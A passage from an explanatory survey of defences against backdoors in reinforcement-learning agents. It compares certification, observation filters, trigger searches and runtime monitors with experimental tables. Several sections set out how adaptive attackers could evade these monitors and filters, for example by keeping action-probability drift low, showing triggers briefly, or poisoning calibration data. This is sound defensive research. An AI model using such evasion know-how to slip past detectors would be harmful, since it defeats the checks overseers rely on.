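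To certify an action, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and count their votes. Suppose a training run has a 60% chance of producing a policy that prefers one action and a 28% chance of producing a policy that prefers another. Ignoring δ, poisoning can at most divide the first probability by e^ε and multiply the second by e^ε, so the first stays higher as long as ε is below 0.38.

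The developer has to estimate these probabilities from the 50 votes, and the certificate has to hold with 99.9% confidence. With three actions and a 30–14 split, the method's formulas put the first probability as low as about 35% and the second as high as about 53%. The method would therefore certify nothing, whereas COPA would certify a budget of 7 or 8. The method does well when the policies nearly all agree. With a unanimous vote, the bounds are about 85% and 15%, and the certificate holds for any ε up to about 0.87.

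The certificate for the return follows from the same guarantee:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(clean) − bδ)

J is the expected return and b is the highest possible return. Returns cannot be negative in this version. If J(clean) is 80, b is 100, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, the poisoned agent's expected return is at least about 48. Liu and colleagues estimate J(clean) by running 500 episodes, ten with each policy, and lower the estimate to allow for sampling error.

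The certificate for expected return requires no search through possible paths, because the return is another outcome of training. It therefore works for full episodes, random environments and continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. The certificate for individual actions requires discrete actions, because it counts votes. The expected return is also averaged over the random noise in training, so any one of the 50 policies could do worse than the certified minimum.

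The main results use Rényi differential privacy, a version that measures more precisely how a record's effect builds up over many updates. In Freeway, the average budget at one noise level was 58.7 trajectories with this version and 0.7 with the standard one above. Much of a certificate's size can therefore depend on how precise the proof is.

### Comparing the two methods

Liu and colleagues ran both methods on their own datasets, using 50 policies for each. The table shows their results for DQN agents. The noise level is relative to the maximum size of a record's contribution, and budgets are measured in trajectories.

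| Game | Defence | Score on clean data | Average budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | Noise 1.0 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 37 |
| Freeway | Noise 2.0 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway | Noise 3.0 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 136 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | Noise 1.0 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 98 |
| Breakout | Noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
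| Breakout | Noise 2.0 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 117 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |

In Freeway, the noisy method is clearly better. With noise at 2.0, it scores about the same as COPA but tolerates nearly six times as many poisoned trajectories on average. In Breakout, at a similar score, its largest budget is four times COPA's, but its average budget is only slightly higher. The noisy method evidently gives very large budgets in a few states and little or nothing in most others.

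Both defences lowered the Freeway agent's score by about a fifth. COPA reduced the score more here than in the original study, probably because this dataset has only 976 trajectories, or about 20 for each policy. Adding more noise allows a certificate to cover a larger poisoning budget, but it also lowers the score by an amount that depends on the learning algorithm. In Breakout, raising the noise from 1.0 to 2.0 reduced DQN's score by 27% and that of another algorithm, C51, by 72%.

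Liu and colleagues report a much larger difference in their headline comparison. In Freeway, they certify that the return falls by less than half with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The first figure is about 70 of 976 trajectories, while the second is about 10 of the 121,892 in the original COPA study. The equivalent counts for Breakout are about 75 and 16. The new method therefore tolerates five to seven times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA, and does so over full episodes. The Freeway percentages differ by a factor of about 900 because the datasets differ so much in size. The new method's advantage might grow with larger datasets, because each record would enter training less often, whereas the number of poisoned trajectories COPA can tolerate never exceeds half its number of policies.

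An attacker who scatters changes across a dataset is harder to certify against. At a noise level of 2.0, the average certified budget for actions in Freeway was about 146 transitions out of two million, or 0.007%. The Q-Incept attack needed a poisoning rate of 0.03%, but it was online and on a different game, Q\*bert.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on Half-Cheetah, which has continuous actions. Ordinary training gave a return of 96.5, and training with noise at 2.0 gave 87.0. They then poisoned the rewards in some of the 2,000 trajectories.

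| Trajectories poisoned | Return, random rewards | Return, reversed rewards | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

The agent stayed well above the certified minimum, as it should. The gap could mean that the certificate is too cautious or that the attacks were weak. Xu, Gumaste and Singh had already found that tests of this kind were too weak.

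### States that contain a trigger

COPA's certificate for an action applies to any state, including one that contains a trigger. Suppose a checkerboard appears on the screen and the vote is 30–14. If the attacker added no more than seven trajectories, an agent trained on clean data would have chosen the same action, so a backdoor did not cause the choice.

The developer has to compute this certificate for the triggered state itself. Large budgets from ordinary test episodes don't apply to a screen with a checkerboard on it, where the policies may vote quite differently. Since the agent counts votes as it acts, a developer could program it to stop or ask for help whenever the margin is small. This might be practical in Freeway, but it would cause constant false alarms in Breakout, where the average budget is about two trajectories.

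A successful attack can also produce a large margin. If an attacker plants the same backdoor in all 50 parts of the dataset, all 50 policies may choose the target action, and the formula gives the highest possible budget. The certificate is still correct, because changing 24 trajectories would not alter the vote, but the attacker changed more than 24 to plant the backdoor.

Voting can weaken backdoors in practice as well as in theory. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests on language models, it reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

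Certificates for the return are less useful against backdoors, because developers compute them in an environment without the trigger. Liu and colleagues' inequality would also hold with the trigger present, but J(clean) would then be the return of an agent trained on clean data and shown the trigger. Such an agent should hardly react to a small patch, so a backdoor planted within the budget could do only limited damage. But the developer would need to know what the trigger looks like to calculate that limit.

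## Filtering triggers out of observations

Certificates and robust training only help people who train their own agents. Someone who downloads a finished agent can't change how it was trained but still controls its observations. If a filter removes the trigger from every observation before it reaches the agent, the backdoor stays inactive however the attacker planted it.

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents such a filter for users who lack the resources to retrain the agent. The user doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, or even whether the agent has a backdoor, but they need somewhere to run the agent without an attacker present, such as an enclosed test track for a self-driving car.

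### How the filter works

The method treats each observation as a list of D numbers, or equivalently as a point in a space with D dimensions. It has four steps:

1. Run the suspect agent in the trusted environment and record a sample of clean observations.
2. Use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix calculation, to find the directions in which these observations vary and how much they vary along each one.
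3. Keep the d directions with the most variation, which together form the clean subspace.
4. Once the agent is in use, project each new observation onto the clean subspace, which means replacing it with the nearest point there, and give the agent the result.

Suppose a car's observation is two speed readings from sensors that always agree. Clean observations such as (10, 10) and (20, 20) lie on a single line. The filter keeps the direction of that line and discards the perpendicular direction, so projection replaces both readings with their average. The table shows what happens to three possible triggers when the true speed is 20.

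| Trigger | Observation with trigger | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one reading by 4 and lower the other by 4 | (24, 16) | (20, 20) |
| Raise one reading by 8 | (28, 20) | (24, 24) |
| Raise both readings by 8 | (28, 28) | (28, 28) |

The filter removes a trigger completely only if the trigger leaves the average unchanged. A trigger that raises both readings produces an observation that looks like ordinary driving at a higher speed, so the filter does not change it.

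Bharti and colleagues use another two-dimensional example to show how much harm a single triggered step can do. With γ = 0.9, going left at the start is worth 9, for the same reason as the ordinary action in the Prosper example, while going right earns 1 and then nothing. In normal play, the agent visits only states on a horizontal line. The attacker shifts the observed position up to a point where the backdoored policy goes right. Projection moves the observation back to the line, so the agent goes left.

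### The guarantee

Bharti and colleagues proved a limit on how much return the filtered agent can lose, even while an attacker shows it triggers:

V\* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

V\* is the best possible return and V is the filtered agent's return. Each λ is the variance of clean observations along a discarded direction, and L limits how sharply the agent's action probabilities can change between similar observations. The first term therefore represents the loss from discarding genuine information. The second term, ε, comes from estimating the clean subspace from a limited sample and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

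The proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. The trigger then doesn't change an observation's projection, so the agent acts as it would without the trigger. This holds even if the attacker chooses each trigger after seeing everything that has happened so far. The proof also assumes that the agent plays optimally without a trigger and that triggered observations aren't too large on average.

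Even when these assumptions hold, the requirements are hard to meet. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound is informative only if L times the square root of the discarded variance is below 0.01. The required number of clean observations is of order D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). In Breakout, where D is 28,224, reducing ε to 10 would take about 28 billion observations, ignoring the other factors in the formula.

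In practice, the filter needed far fewer clean observations. Bharti and colleagues tested it on two games, using backdoors planted by reward poisoning. In Boxing, the agent observed 32 numbers from the game's memory, and the trigger changed one of them to 255 from its normal constant value of 0. The backdoored agent then walked up to its opponent and let itself be hit. With no more than 24 clean observations, the filter restored the agent's normal score.

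In Breakout, the trigger was a small square in the top left of the screen, and the filter needed tens of thousands of observations to restore the normal score. It kept about 20,000 directions, which requires at least 20,000 observations because each observation can add at most one direction. Keeping too many or too few directions lowered the score. Bharti and colleagues chose the number by looking for a sharp drop in variation from one direction to the next, which a user can do without knowing the trigger.

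Both triggers were in places where nothing happens in ordinary play, which suits the filter. Images from real cameras rarely have such places, because changes in light and viewpoint affect every pixel. A filter for a real car would probably have to discard directions that contain some useful information, or keep directions that an attacker could use.

### Triggers that resemble ordinary observations

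*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested the filter in Breakout with a missing tile as the trigger. Players remove tiles throughout the game, so a gap looks normal, but the game's mechanics make this particular gap practically impossible unless the attacker creates it. Apart from the trigger, the paper used TrojDRL's method to plant the backdoor.

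The filter failed to restore the agent's score when the trigger was present at any sample size tested, and changing the number of directions made little difference. The pixels of a tile vary in clean play, so the filter has to keep the directions that describe them. It can remove changes that never occur in clean observations, but it can't detect an unusual combination of changes that are individually normal.

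Many of the triggers in earlier sections would probably pass through a filter for the same reason. An opponent who stands still for four steps produces ordinary frames. Gong and colleagues set three of a robot's sensor readings to their median values, and Li and colleagues changed the reading that most influenced the agent's choices. A filter that removed variation in such a reading would also remove information the agent needs.

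Vyas and colleagues later looked for triggers in the agent's neural activations instead. The next section covers this approach with the other detectors.

### Attackers who know the filter

Rathbun and colleagues tested the filter against Q-Incept in Q\*bert. They tried different thresholds for how much variation a direction needs for the filter to keep it. Against an attacker who ignored the filter, the best threshold cut the attack success rate to 18% while the agent still played well. A real defender would struggle to find that threshold, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

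When the attacker knew about the filter, every threshold either let the attack succeed or ruined the agent's normal play. The filter left a large remnant of the trigger visible on the screen, and a backdoor can respond to a remnant as well as to the original pattern. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that the defence is broken.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that projection removes the trigger completely. The filter weakened the unprepared attacker's backdoor only because that backdoor responded to the original pattern and not to the part that remained after filtering.

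### The cost to normal play

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compared the filter with several other defences, including their own. They measured average scores over 1,000 episodes in three Atari games, using TrojDRL backdoors.

| Game | No trigger, no filter | No trigger, filter | Trigger, no filter | Trigger, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
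| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

The filter greatly reduced the harm the trigger did. In Breakout and Seaquest, the filtered agent scored about the same with the trigger as without it, as the theory predicts. But the filter also lowered the agent's normal score by 46% to 61%. This loss would occur in every episode, even when the agent has no backdoor.

Yu and colleagues blame the projection itself for the lost score, but a small calibration sample may have contributed. Their timing test calibrated the filter on ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each. If they did the same when measuring the scores, the filter had at most 20,000 observations, many of them nearly identical. Bharti and colleagues used 32,768 observations for their main Breakout filter and recovered the normal score. Rathbun and colleagues also found a setting in Q\*bert that preserved normal play, so filtering doesn't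 have to halve the score.

The filter is also slow on images. In the timing test, it took about 56 minutes to set up, and 1,000 episodes then took about 77 minutes instead of about 14. Vyas and colleagues reported a run time of several days, longer than it took to train the agent. Projecting one Breakout observation with a full matrix takes about 800 million multiplications, because the work grows with the square of the number of values in the observation.

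### Full recovery in a radio network

The most favourable results come from a much smaller problem. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, July 2026) applied the filter to agents that control mobile phone networks. Some networks now let operators install control programs from outside vendors, and a malicious vendor could supply one with a backdoor. The agent observes eight measurements, such as data rates, error rates and signal strength, over the last 20 time steps, for a total of 160 numbers. The filter kept 20 directions.

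Uddin and colleagues planted backdoors with versions of TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. The triggers made the agent choose a harmful action, and its return fell from about 0.17 to about −4.7 in most cases. The filter restored the full return against all four attacks. Recovery stayed at 100% when they reduced the clean sample from 2,048 to eight.

Part of the explanation is that the measurements are closely related, so a few directions describe most of their variation. Each of the eight samples may also be a whole episode rather than a single state. The paper calls them "states" in one place and "episodes" in others, and episodes in the evaluation last 50 steps. Eight single states would not be enough to identify the 20 directions that the filter is supposed to keep.

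The radio task is also unusually easy, because the agent has only two actions and the harmless one is correct in every state. An agent that ignored its observations and always chose that action would do well, so the filter can destroy a lot of useful information without lowering the score. In Breakout, the correct move changes with the position of a small ball. Most of the damage in the radio task came from a penalty that the researchers subtracted for each harmful action. Without the penalty, the return under attack was −0.16.

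The main difference, though, is in the triggers. Uddin and colleagues designed changes to the measurements, then removed the part of each change that lay inside the clean subspace. This guaranteed that every trigger in the main test satisfied the theorem's assumption, but a real attacker has no reason to remove that part.

They also tested the unaltered triggers. The table gives the share of each trigger that lies outside the clean subspace and how much of the lost return each defence recovered. The last column gives results for an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct clean observations.

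| Attack | Share outside the clean subspace | Recovered by the filter | Recovered by an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The filter worked only against BadRL, whose trigger was almost entirely outside the clean subspace. Each share is the length of the discarded part divided by the length of the whole trigger, which can make the other triggers look easier to remove than they are. In the car example, raising one reading by 8 gives a share of 71%, but the agent still receives half the change in average speed that the attacker could have made by raising both readings. With a share of 67.4%, the part that remains is still about 74% as long as the original trigger.

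The filter can also raise an alarm when it removes an unusually large part of an observation. This alarm detected the specially constructed triggers almost perfectly but did little better than chance on the original SleeperNets, Q-Incept and TrojDRL triggers. With TrojDRL, the filter often removed less from triggered observations than from clean ones.

The filter can fail if its clean sample contains triggered observations. When these made up 10% of the sample, recovery against the original BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero, because the filter learned to treat the trigger's directions as normal. An attacker might be able to contaminate the sample this way if the operator calibrates the filter on a live network instead of in a closed test.

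An autoencoder can learn curved patterns as well as straight directions, which probably explains why it recovered so much more. However, it also had the advantage of a task with one correct action, and Uddin and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who had prepared for it. Such an attacker could look for a trigger that survives reconstruction, as the attacker in Q\*bert exploited what survived projection.

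## Finding and suppressing backdoors in trained agents

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it changes what the agent does. The agent's behaviour is therefore a better guide than a filter on its observations, which cannot identify the changes that affect the agent. Someone who has downloaded a suspect agent can search for signals that make it misbehave and then retrain it to ignore them, or leave it unchanged and watch for signs of a backdoor while it runs.

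### Training an opponent to find the trigger

PolicyCleanse looks for the kind of backdoor that Wang and colleagues planted, in which certain moves by an opponent trigger behaviour that makes the agent lose. The defender trains a new opponent against the suspect agent and rewards it for lowering the agent's reward. If the agent has a backdoor, the opponent may discover moves that activate it.

A skilful opponent would also lower the reward of a clean agent, so the defender has to tell skilful play from a trigger. The opponent acts for 10 steps in games between humanoid robots, or 40 in a race between four-legged "ants", and then stands still for 50 steps. A clean agent should do well once the opponent stops, while a triggered one keeps failing. In the humanoid games, the agent counts as triggered if it falls over. In the ant race, it counts as triggered if its reward over the 50 steps is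 at least about six typical deviations below its median against an opponent that never moves. If the median is 20 and the typical deviation is 2, the threshold is about 8.

The search doesn't always succeed, because the agent's response depends on the starting positions. For the backdoors hardest to find, it succeeded with at least 11.6% of random seeds. At that rate, 60 independent attempts would find a trigger about 99.9% of the time. *PolicyCleanse* reports that the method correctly classified 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of agent. The moves the search found often differed from the attacker's trigger but had the same effect.

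To remove the backdoor, the defender replaces the agent's actions in failed episodes with ones that earn more reward. The agent then learns to imitate these corrected episodes along with normal games. In every game, this raised the win rate by at least 3 percentage points more than the further training that Wang and colleagues had tried. A full search took about six hours per agent, although the first trigger usually appeared within two and a half hours, and retraining took almost two more hours.

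PolicyCleanse assumes that the defender can see accurate rewards and that a triggered agent soon does much worse. It would probably miss the backdoor that Liu and colleagues planted, where the agent only has to stand still for four steps.

*PolicyCleanse* also tests its defence against an adaptive attacker, who made the agent fail more slowly. The attacker ran PolicyCleanse after each change and stopped once it no longer detected a backdoor. This evaded detection in all four games after 10 to 13 rounds, but it made the attack more than 19.6% less effective. In three games, the agent failed little more often than a clean one. It also took 14% to 59% more steps to fail, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

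The paper lists sensitivity to adaptive attacks as a limitation, but the method's designers argue that attackers would have little reason to evade it, given what they would have to give up. They tested an attacker who had full use of the defence but varied only how badly the losing policy played, and they used one agent per game. Another attacker might keep the rapid failure and choose a trigger that is harder to find, and the designers acknowledge that better attacks may exist.

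### Reconstructing triggers with BIRD and SHINE

BIRD (Xuan Chen and colleagues, 2023) and SHINE (Zhuowen Yuan and colleagues, 2024) handle a wider range of backdoors, including those triggered by patches on a game screen. Both try to reconstruct the trigger and then fine-tune the agent to ignore it.

BIRD needs clean data, the agent's weights and, according to *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), the agent's value network, which estimates the expected return from each state. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes BIRD's fine-tuning stage as removing neurons that are sensitive to the backdoor. SHINE also needs the weights, but it is designed for an environment where the trigger may already be present. It examines complete episodes to find the steps at which the backdoor was active. This could help a user explain why an agent failed, but it comes too late to prevent the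 first failure.

According to Yu and colleagues, the two rely on unusual rewards to find the trigger. Both methods would therefore have difficulty with a backdoor whose effect on the reward is small or delayed.

It is also unclear how easily others can reproduce SHINE's results. Chen and colleagues used the official code and exchanged several emails with its lead developer, but could not match the published performance on Atari games. But Yu and colleagues found SHINE to be one of the strongest defences in their comparison.

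Neither team designed an attack to defeat BIRD or SHINE, so their comparisons only show how well the two defences work against existing attacks. Vyas and colleagues reported at the 2026 AAAI conference that a backdoor added by editing an agent's weights after training evaded both defences.

### Unusual activity inside the network

A defender who lacks the resources to retrain the agent may still be able to stop it when the trigger appears. In a 2024 study, Vyas and colleagues looked for signs of a trigger in the agent's neuron activations, the numbers its network computes when turning an observation into an action.

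The experiments used a small grid world in which the agent must cross a river of lava through a gap to reach a goal. Each map also contains three extra squares of lava. When these line up with the river to form a cross, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. Each part of this trigger is normal in the grid world, and only the arrangement is rare. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent and a clean one both reached the goal about 95% of the time.

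The detector uses only clean episodes for calibration:

1. Record the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes.
2. Find the normal range of each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile.
3. Count how many activations fall outside these ranges in a new episode, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

With the percentiles above, 64 neurons produce an average of between two and three readings outside the normal range on each clean step, so the detector has to look for an unusually high number.

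The best version detected 92% of episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of clean ones. These rates are good for such a simple method, but if only one episode in a thousand contained a trigger, about 97% of alarms would be false.

Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of percentiles with 80 alarm thresholds each and reported the rates for the most successful combination. A real defender could use clean episodes to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, but would have no triggered episodes for finding the best detector. The results also apply to whole episodes, so they do not show how often the alarm would sound before the agent reached the lava.

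The study used one backdoored agent and one trigger, and did not test an attacker who knew about the monitoring. Hiding the trigger in the environment would not be enough to defeat this detector, but an attacker who controls training could train the agent to keep its activations within their normal ranges when the trigger is present.

### Unusual action probabilities

BehaviorGuard, the defence that Yu and colleagues developed, looks only at the probabilities the agent assigns to its actions. The defender first runs the agent in clean conditions and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability. At every later step, the drift score measures how unusual the current probabilities are:

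drift = ½ · Σ [(p − μ) / (σ + ε)]²

Here p is the current probability of an action, the sum covers all actions, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the probability of each action has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the current probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, each is half a standard deviation from its mean, so the drift score is 0.25. If a trigger changes them to 0.98 and 0.02, each is 2.4 standard deviations from its mean and the score rises to 5.76.

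BehaviorGuard scores a whole run by combining its average drift score with the share of steps that have rare scores. It flags the run as suspicious if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so it falsely flags about 5% of clean runs.

BehaviorGuard can also intervene during an episode. If the drift score is above its clean 95th percentile for five steps in a row, the defence replaces the agent's action half the time. The replacement comes from a list of the actions the agent most often took at each time step in clean runs. Because the replacement doesn't depend on the current state, this may work in a game that unfolds in much the same way each time, but it would be poorly suited to steering a car.

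In games between two agents, the basic score was less reliable because a clean agent's behaviour also changes with its opponent's. Yu and colleagues added a measure of how quickly the distribution of scores changes. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method detected 88% to 92% of triggered episodes with this measure and 45% to 52% without it.

### How much performance each defence restored

Yu and colleagues compared BehaviorGuard with BIRD and SHINE by measuring how much of the performance lost to the trigger each defence restored. A recovery of 0 means the defence did not help, and 1 means the agent did as well as it had without the trigger. In Breakout, for example, the agent scored 445 without the trigger, 33 with it, and 518 with both the trigger and BehaviorGuard, which gives a recovery of (518 − 33) / (445 − 33), or about 1.18.

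| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Rewards within the normal range | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Patch that moves between corners over four steps | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sequence of moves in a cooperative game | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The ordinary attacks include TrojDRL in four Atari games and Wang and colleagues' method in three competitive games. SHINE did slightly better than BehaviorGuard against these attacks, but the difference is small compared with the variation in the results. It may also come partly from SHINE's extra training. In Breakout without the trigger, SHINE's agents scored 445 before fine-tuning and 505 after.

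BIRD and SHINE recovered much less against Q-Incept, the attack that keeps false rewards within the normal range. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the attack suppressing the unusual rewards that the two methods look for. That explanation is incomplete, because limiting the rewards during training does not change the true rewards a defender sees when running the finished agent. The limits could, however, affect BIRD's value network. An attack with extreme false rewards may leave that network with extreme estimates for triggered states, while Q-Incept leaves ordinary ones.

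BehaviorGuard was also faster to set up. The next table gives average times for the Atari games on the same type of graphics card.

| Defence | Setting up | Running 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14 minutes |
| BIRD | 1 hour 20 minutes | 14 minutes |
| SHINE | 6 hours 45 minutes | 14 minutes |
| BehaviorGuard | 19 minutes | 16 minutes |

BIRD changes the agent once and adds nothing to its running time afterwards. BehaviorGuard checks every step, so its total computing time would exceed BIRD's after about 25,000 episodes. For most users, it matters more that BehaviorGuard doesn't require them to retrain the agent.

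### An attacker who keeps the drift low

Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to minimise the drift score, and left this to future work. Such an attacker might be able to exploit the formula, because its means and standard deviations cover all clean states together. The score therefore measures how unusual a set of probabilities is for the agent overall, not for the current state.

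Suppose the agent in the earlier example is normally confident, and goes left with a probability near 1 in half the states and near 0 in the others. The mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation might be 0.45. The triggered step, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, now has a drift score of only 1.1, while an ordinary step with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 scores 1.0. The detector could hardly distinguish the two, even if going left is disastrous in the current state. An attacker could therefore evade the detector by choosing a target action that the agent often takes and training the backdoor to use it with normal confidence.

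Another weakness is that BehaviorGuard intervenes only when five steps in a row look suspicious, so an attacker who never shows the trigger for more than four steps at a time may avoid any intervention. BadRL does serious damage with only occasional triggers, and if these are scattered, BehaviorGuard would not replace any actions. Yu and colleagues did not include BadRL in their comparison.

### Uncertainty at each step

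PolicyGuard evaluates an action together with the state and the steps that led to it, so an attacker can't count on an action going undetected just because it is common in other situations. It doesn't need access to the agent's weights or action probabilities.

Guo and Huang record 20,000 episodes of the agent's behaviour in a clean environment. A neural network with a memory summarises each episode step by step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions, then learns to predict the final reward from these summaries. Its uncertainty is high for behaviour unlike the recorded episodes, so PolicyGuard uses high uncertainty as a sign that the backdoor is active.

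The model was built for complete episodes, but a detector has to work before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of many recorded episodes and calculates the uncertainty of the current step in each combination. It then averages the middle half of the results. Detection was best with more than 64 endings.

Guo and Huang also prove that triggered steps have higher uncertainty on average. However, they assume that the network's summaries of triggered steps lie farther from the clean examples, which is much of what a defender would want to show. The case for PolicyGuard therefore depends on the experiments.

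The detectors are compared by the probability that they give a triggered step a higher score than a clean one. This probability is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The "learned" backdoors in the table come from training, while the "hard-coded" ones are separate losing policies that take over when the program recognises the trigger.

| Detector | Patch, learned | Opponent's moves, learned | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent's moves, hard-coded |
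|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.90 | – | 0.48 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.72 | – | 0.50 |
| SHINE | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

STRIP, the detector developed for image classifiers, was best at finding learned patches, but it uses the agent's action probabilities and failed completely on hard-coded backdoors. PolicyCleanse also failed on these, probably because its search depends on a neural network reacting slightly to moves that resemble the trigger, whereas a hard-coded rule may react only to the exact moves. Junfeng Guo led both PolicyCleanse and PolicyGuard, so the result is not simply a rival's assessment of the older method. The comparison still puts PolicyCleanse at a disadvantage, because it was designed to judge whole agents, not individual steps.

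Hard-coded backdoors matter mainly when the user receives a complete program or can only query the agent remotely. If the user accepts only the weights of a standard network, the attacker has nowhere to put the hard-coded rule.

PolicyGuard also did well against Q-Incept, catching 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of clean steps. Guo and Huang counted only the first four steps after the trigger appeared, because an agent usually needs at least seven bad steps to fail. The detector is therefore fast enough to be useful, but a 10% false alarm rate means about 20 false alarms in a 200-step episode. PolicyGuard doesn't itself respond to alarms. Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action, but at this rate that would frequently interrupt normal play.

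### Two attacks on PolicyGuard

Guo and Huang tested two adaptive attackers, both with access to the Gaussian process. The first attacked agents in two competitive games. It added noise to the agent's normal actions until their uncertainty matched that of clean behaviour, then trained the agent to take these altered actions when it saw the trigger. The backdoor did not work at poisoning rates of up to 40%, although 20% is normally enough. At higher rates it began to work, but the agent played worse without the trigger and the uncertainty rose well above its clean level.

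The second attacker designed a patch for Breakout that minimised the uncertainty, and trained a backdoor to respond to it. PolicyGuard's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.84.

These tests are more demanding than those for most other detectors of this kind, but in both cases Guo and Huang refitted the Gaussian process after the attack and measured detection with the new version. Some refitting is realistic, since a defender would fit the model to the agent they received. But the attackers had prepared only for the old version, and Guo and Huang suggest that the patch overfitted to it. A stronger attacker would refit the model repeatedly while designing the attack and look for a backdoor that evades every version. The first attacker also started with normal actions plus noise, which is a poor way to find actions that look normal and do serious harm.

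### Searching and replanning

Plan2Cleanse uses planning both to find triggers and to stop the agent from acting on them. The defender needs a simulator and some measure of failure, such as a low reward or a fall, but not the agent's weights.

To find a trigger, Plan2Cleanse builds a tree of possible opponent moves. It tries a move, simulates the agent's response, and records how much reward the agent loses. It then explores more moves near the most damaging ones, and sometimes tries a random move elsewhere. PolicyCleanse searches for the same kind of moves, but has to train a neural network to produce them.

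Chen and colleagues gave each method 1,000 episodes per random seed and measured how often it found a trigger. They used two robot races and a simulated mobile phone network in which a malicious phone sends the trigger to an agent that manages connections.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
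| Network, backdoor nearly always responds | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, backdoor sometimes responds | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, backdoor rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

In the ant race, PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves, a comparison that its designers had not made. It can still find most triggers with enough attempts, and Chen and colleagues note that its success rate in the humanoid race is higher with 3,000 episodes. But Plan2Cleanse was much more efficient, needing an average of 46 simulated steps to find a trigger in the humanoid race, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. Neither method can certify an agent as clean, because a failed search may have missed the trigger.

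Once the agent is running, Plan2Cleanse compares the opponent's moves with the triggers it has found. If a move is close to a trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates several actions for the agent and chooses the one that leads to the highest reward over the next few steps. Otherwise, the agent acts as usual, so its normal performance doesn't change.

In the humanoid race with the trigger present, this raised the agent's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, while retraining with PolicyCleanse raised it to 39.7%. A clean agent won only 47.0% of the time. Planning with an accurate simulator probably helps any agent play better, so some of the gain may have little to do with the backdoor. In the ant race, PolicyCleanse did better, winning 40.3% of the time compared with 31.3% for planning.

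For Atari games, Plan2Cleanse looks for patches instead of moves. It divides the screen into 49 squares, covers each one in turn, and checks whether the agent changes its action. If covering one square often changes the action, that square probably contains the trigger.

| Defence | Pong, trigger | Breakout, trigger | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 16.3 | 1.00 | 22.9 |
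| BIRD | 0.96 | 19.9 | 0.96 | 19.9 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 20.5 | 1.00 | 22.9 |

These scores are low because Chen and colleagues ended each Pong episode after one point and each Breakout episode after 550 steps. BIRD and Plan2Cleanse did about equally well with the trigger present, but BIRD's fine-tuning lowered the agent's normal score. Covering squares suits a trigger that is a small patch in a fixed place, but would probably miss one spread across the screen.

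Planning can take a lot of computation. Each intervention requires about 2,000 simulated steps in the robot races and 600 to 1,000 in the Atari games. In the phone network, where Plan2Cleanse looks only one step ahead, each intervention requires about 50 simulated steps and takes an average of 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that task.

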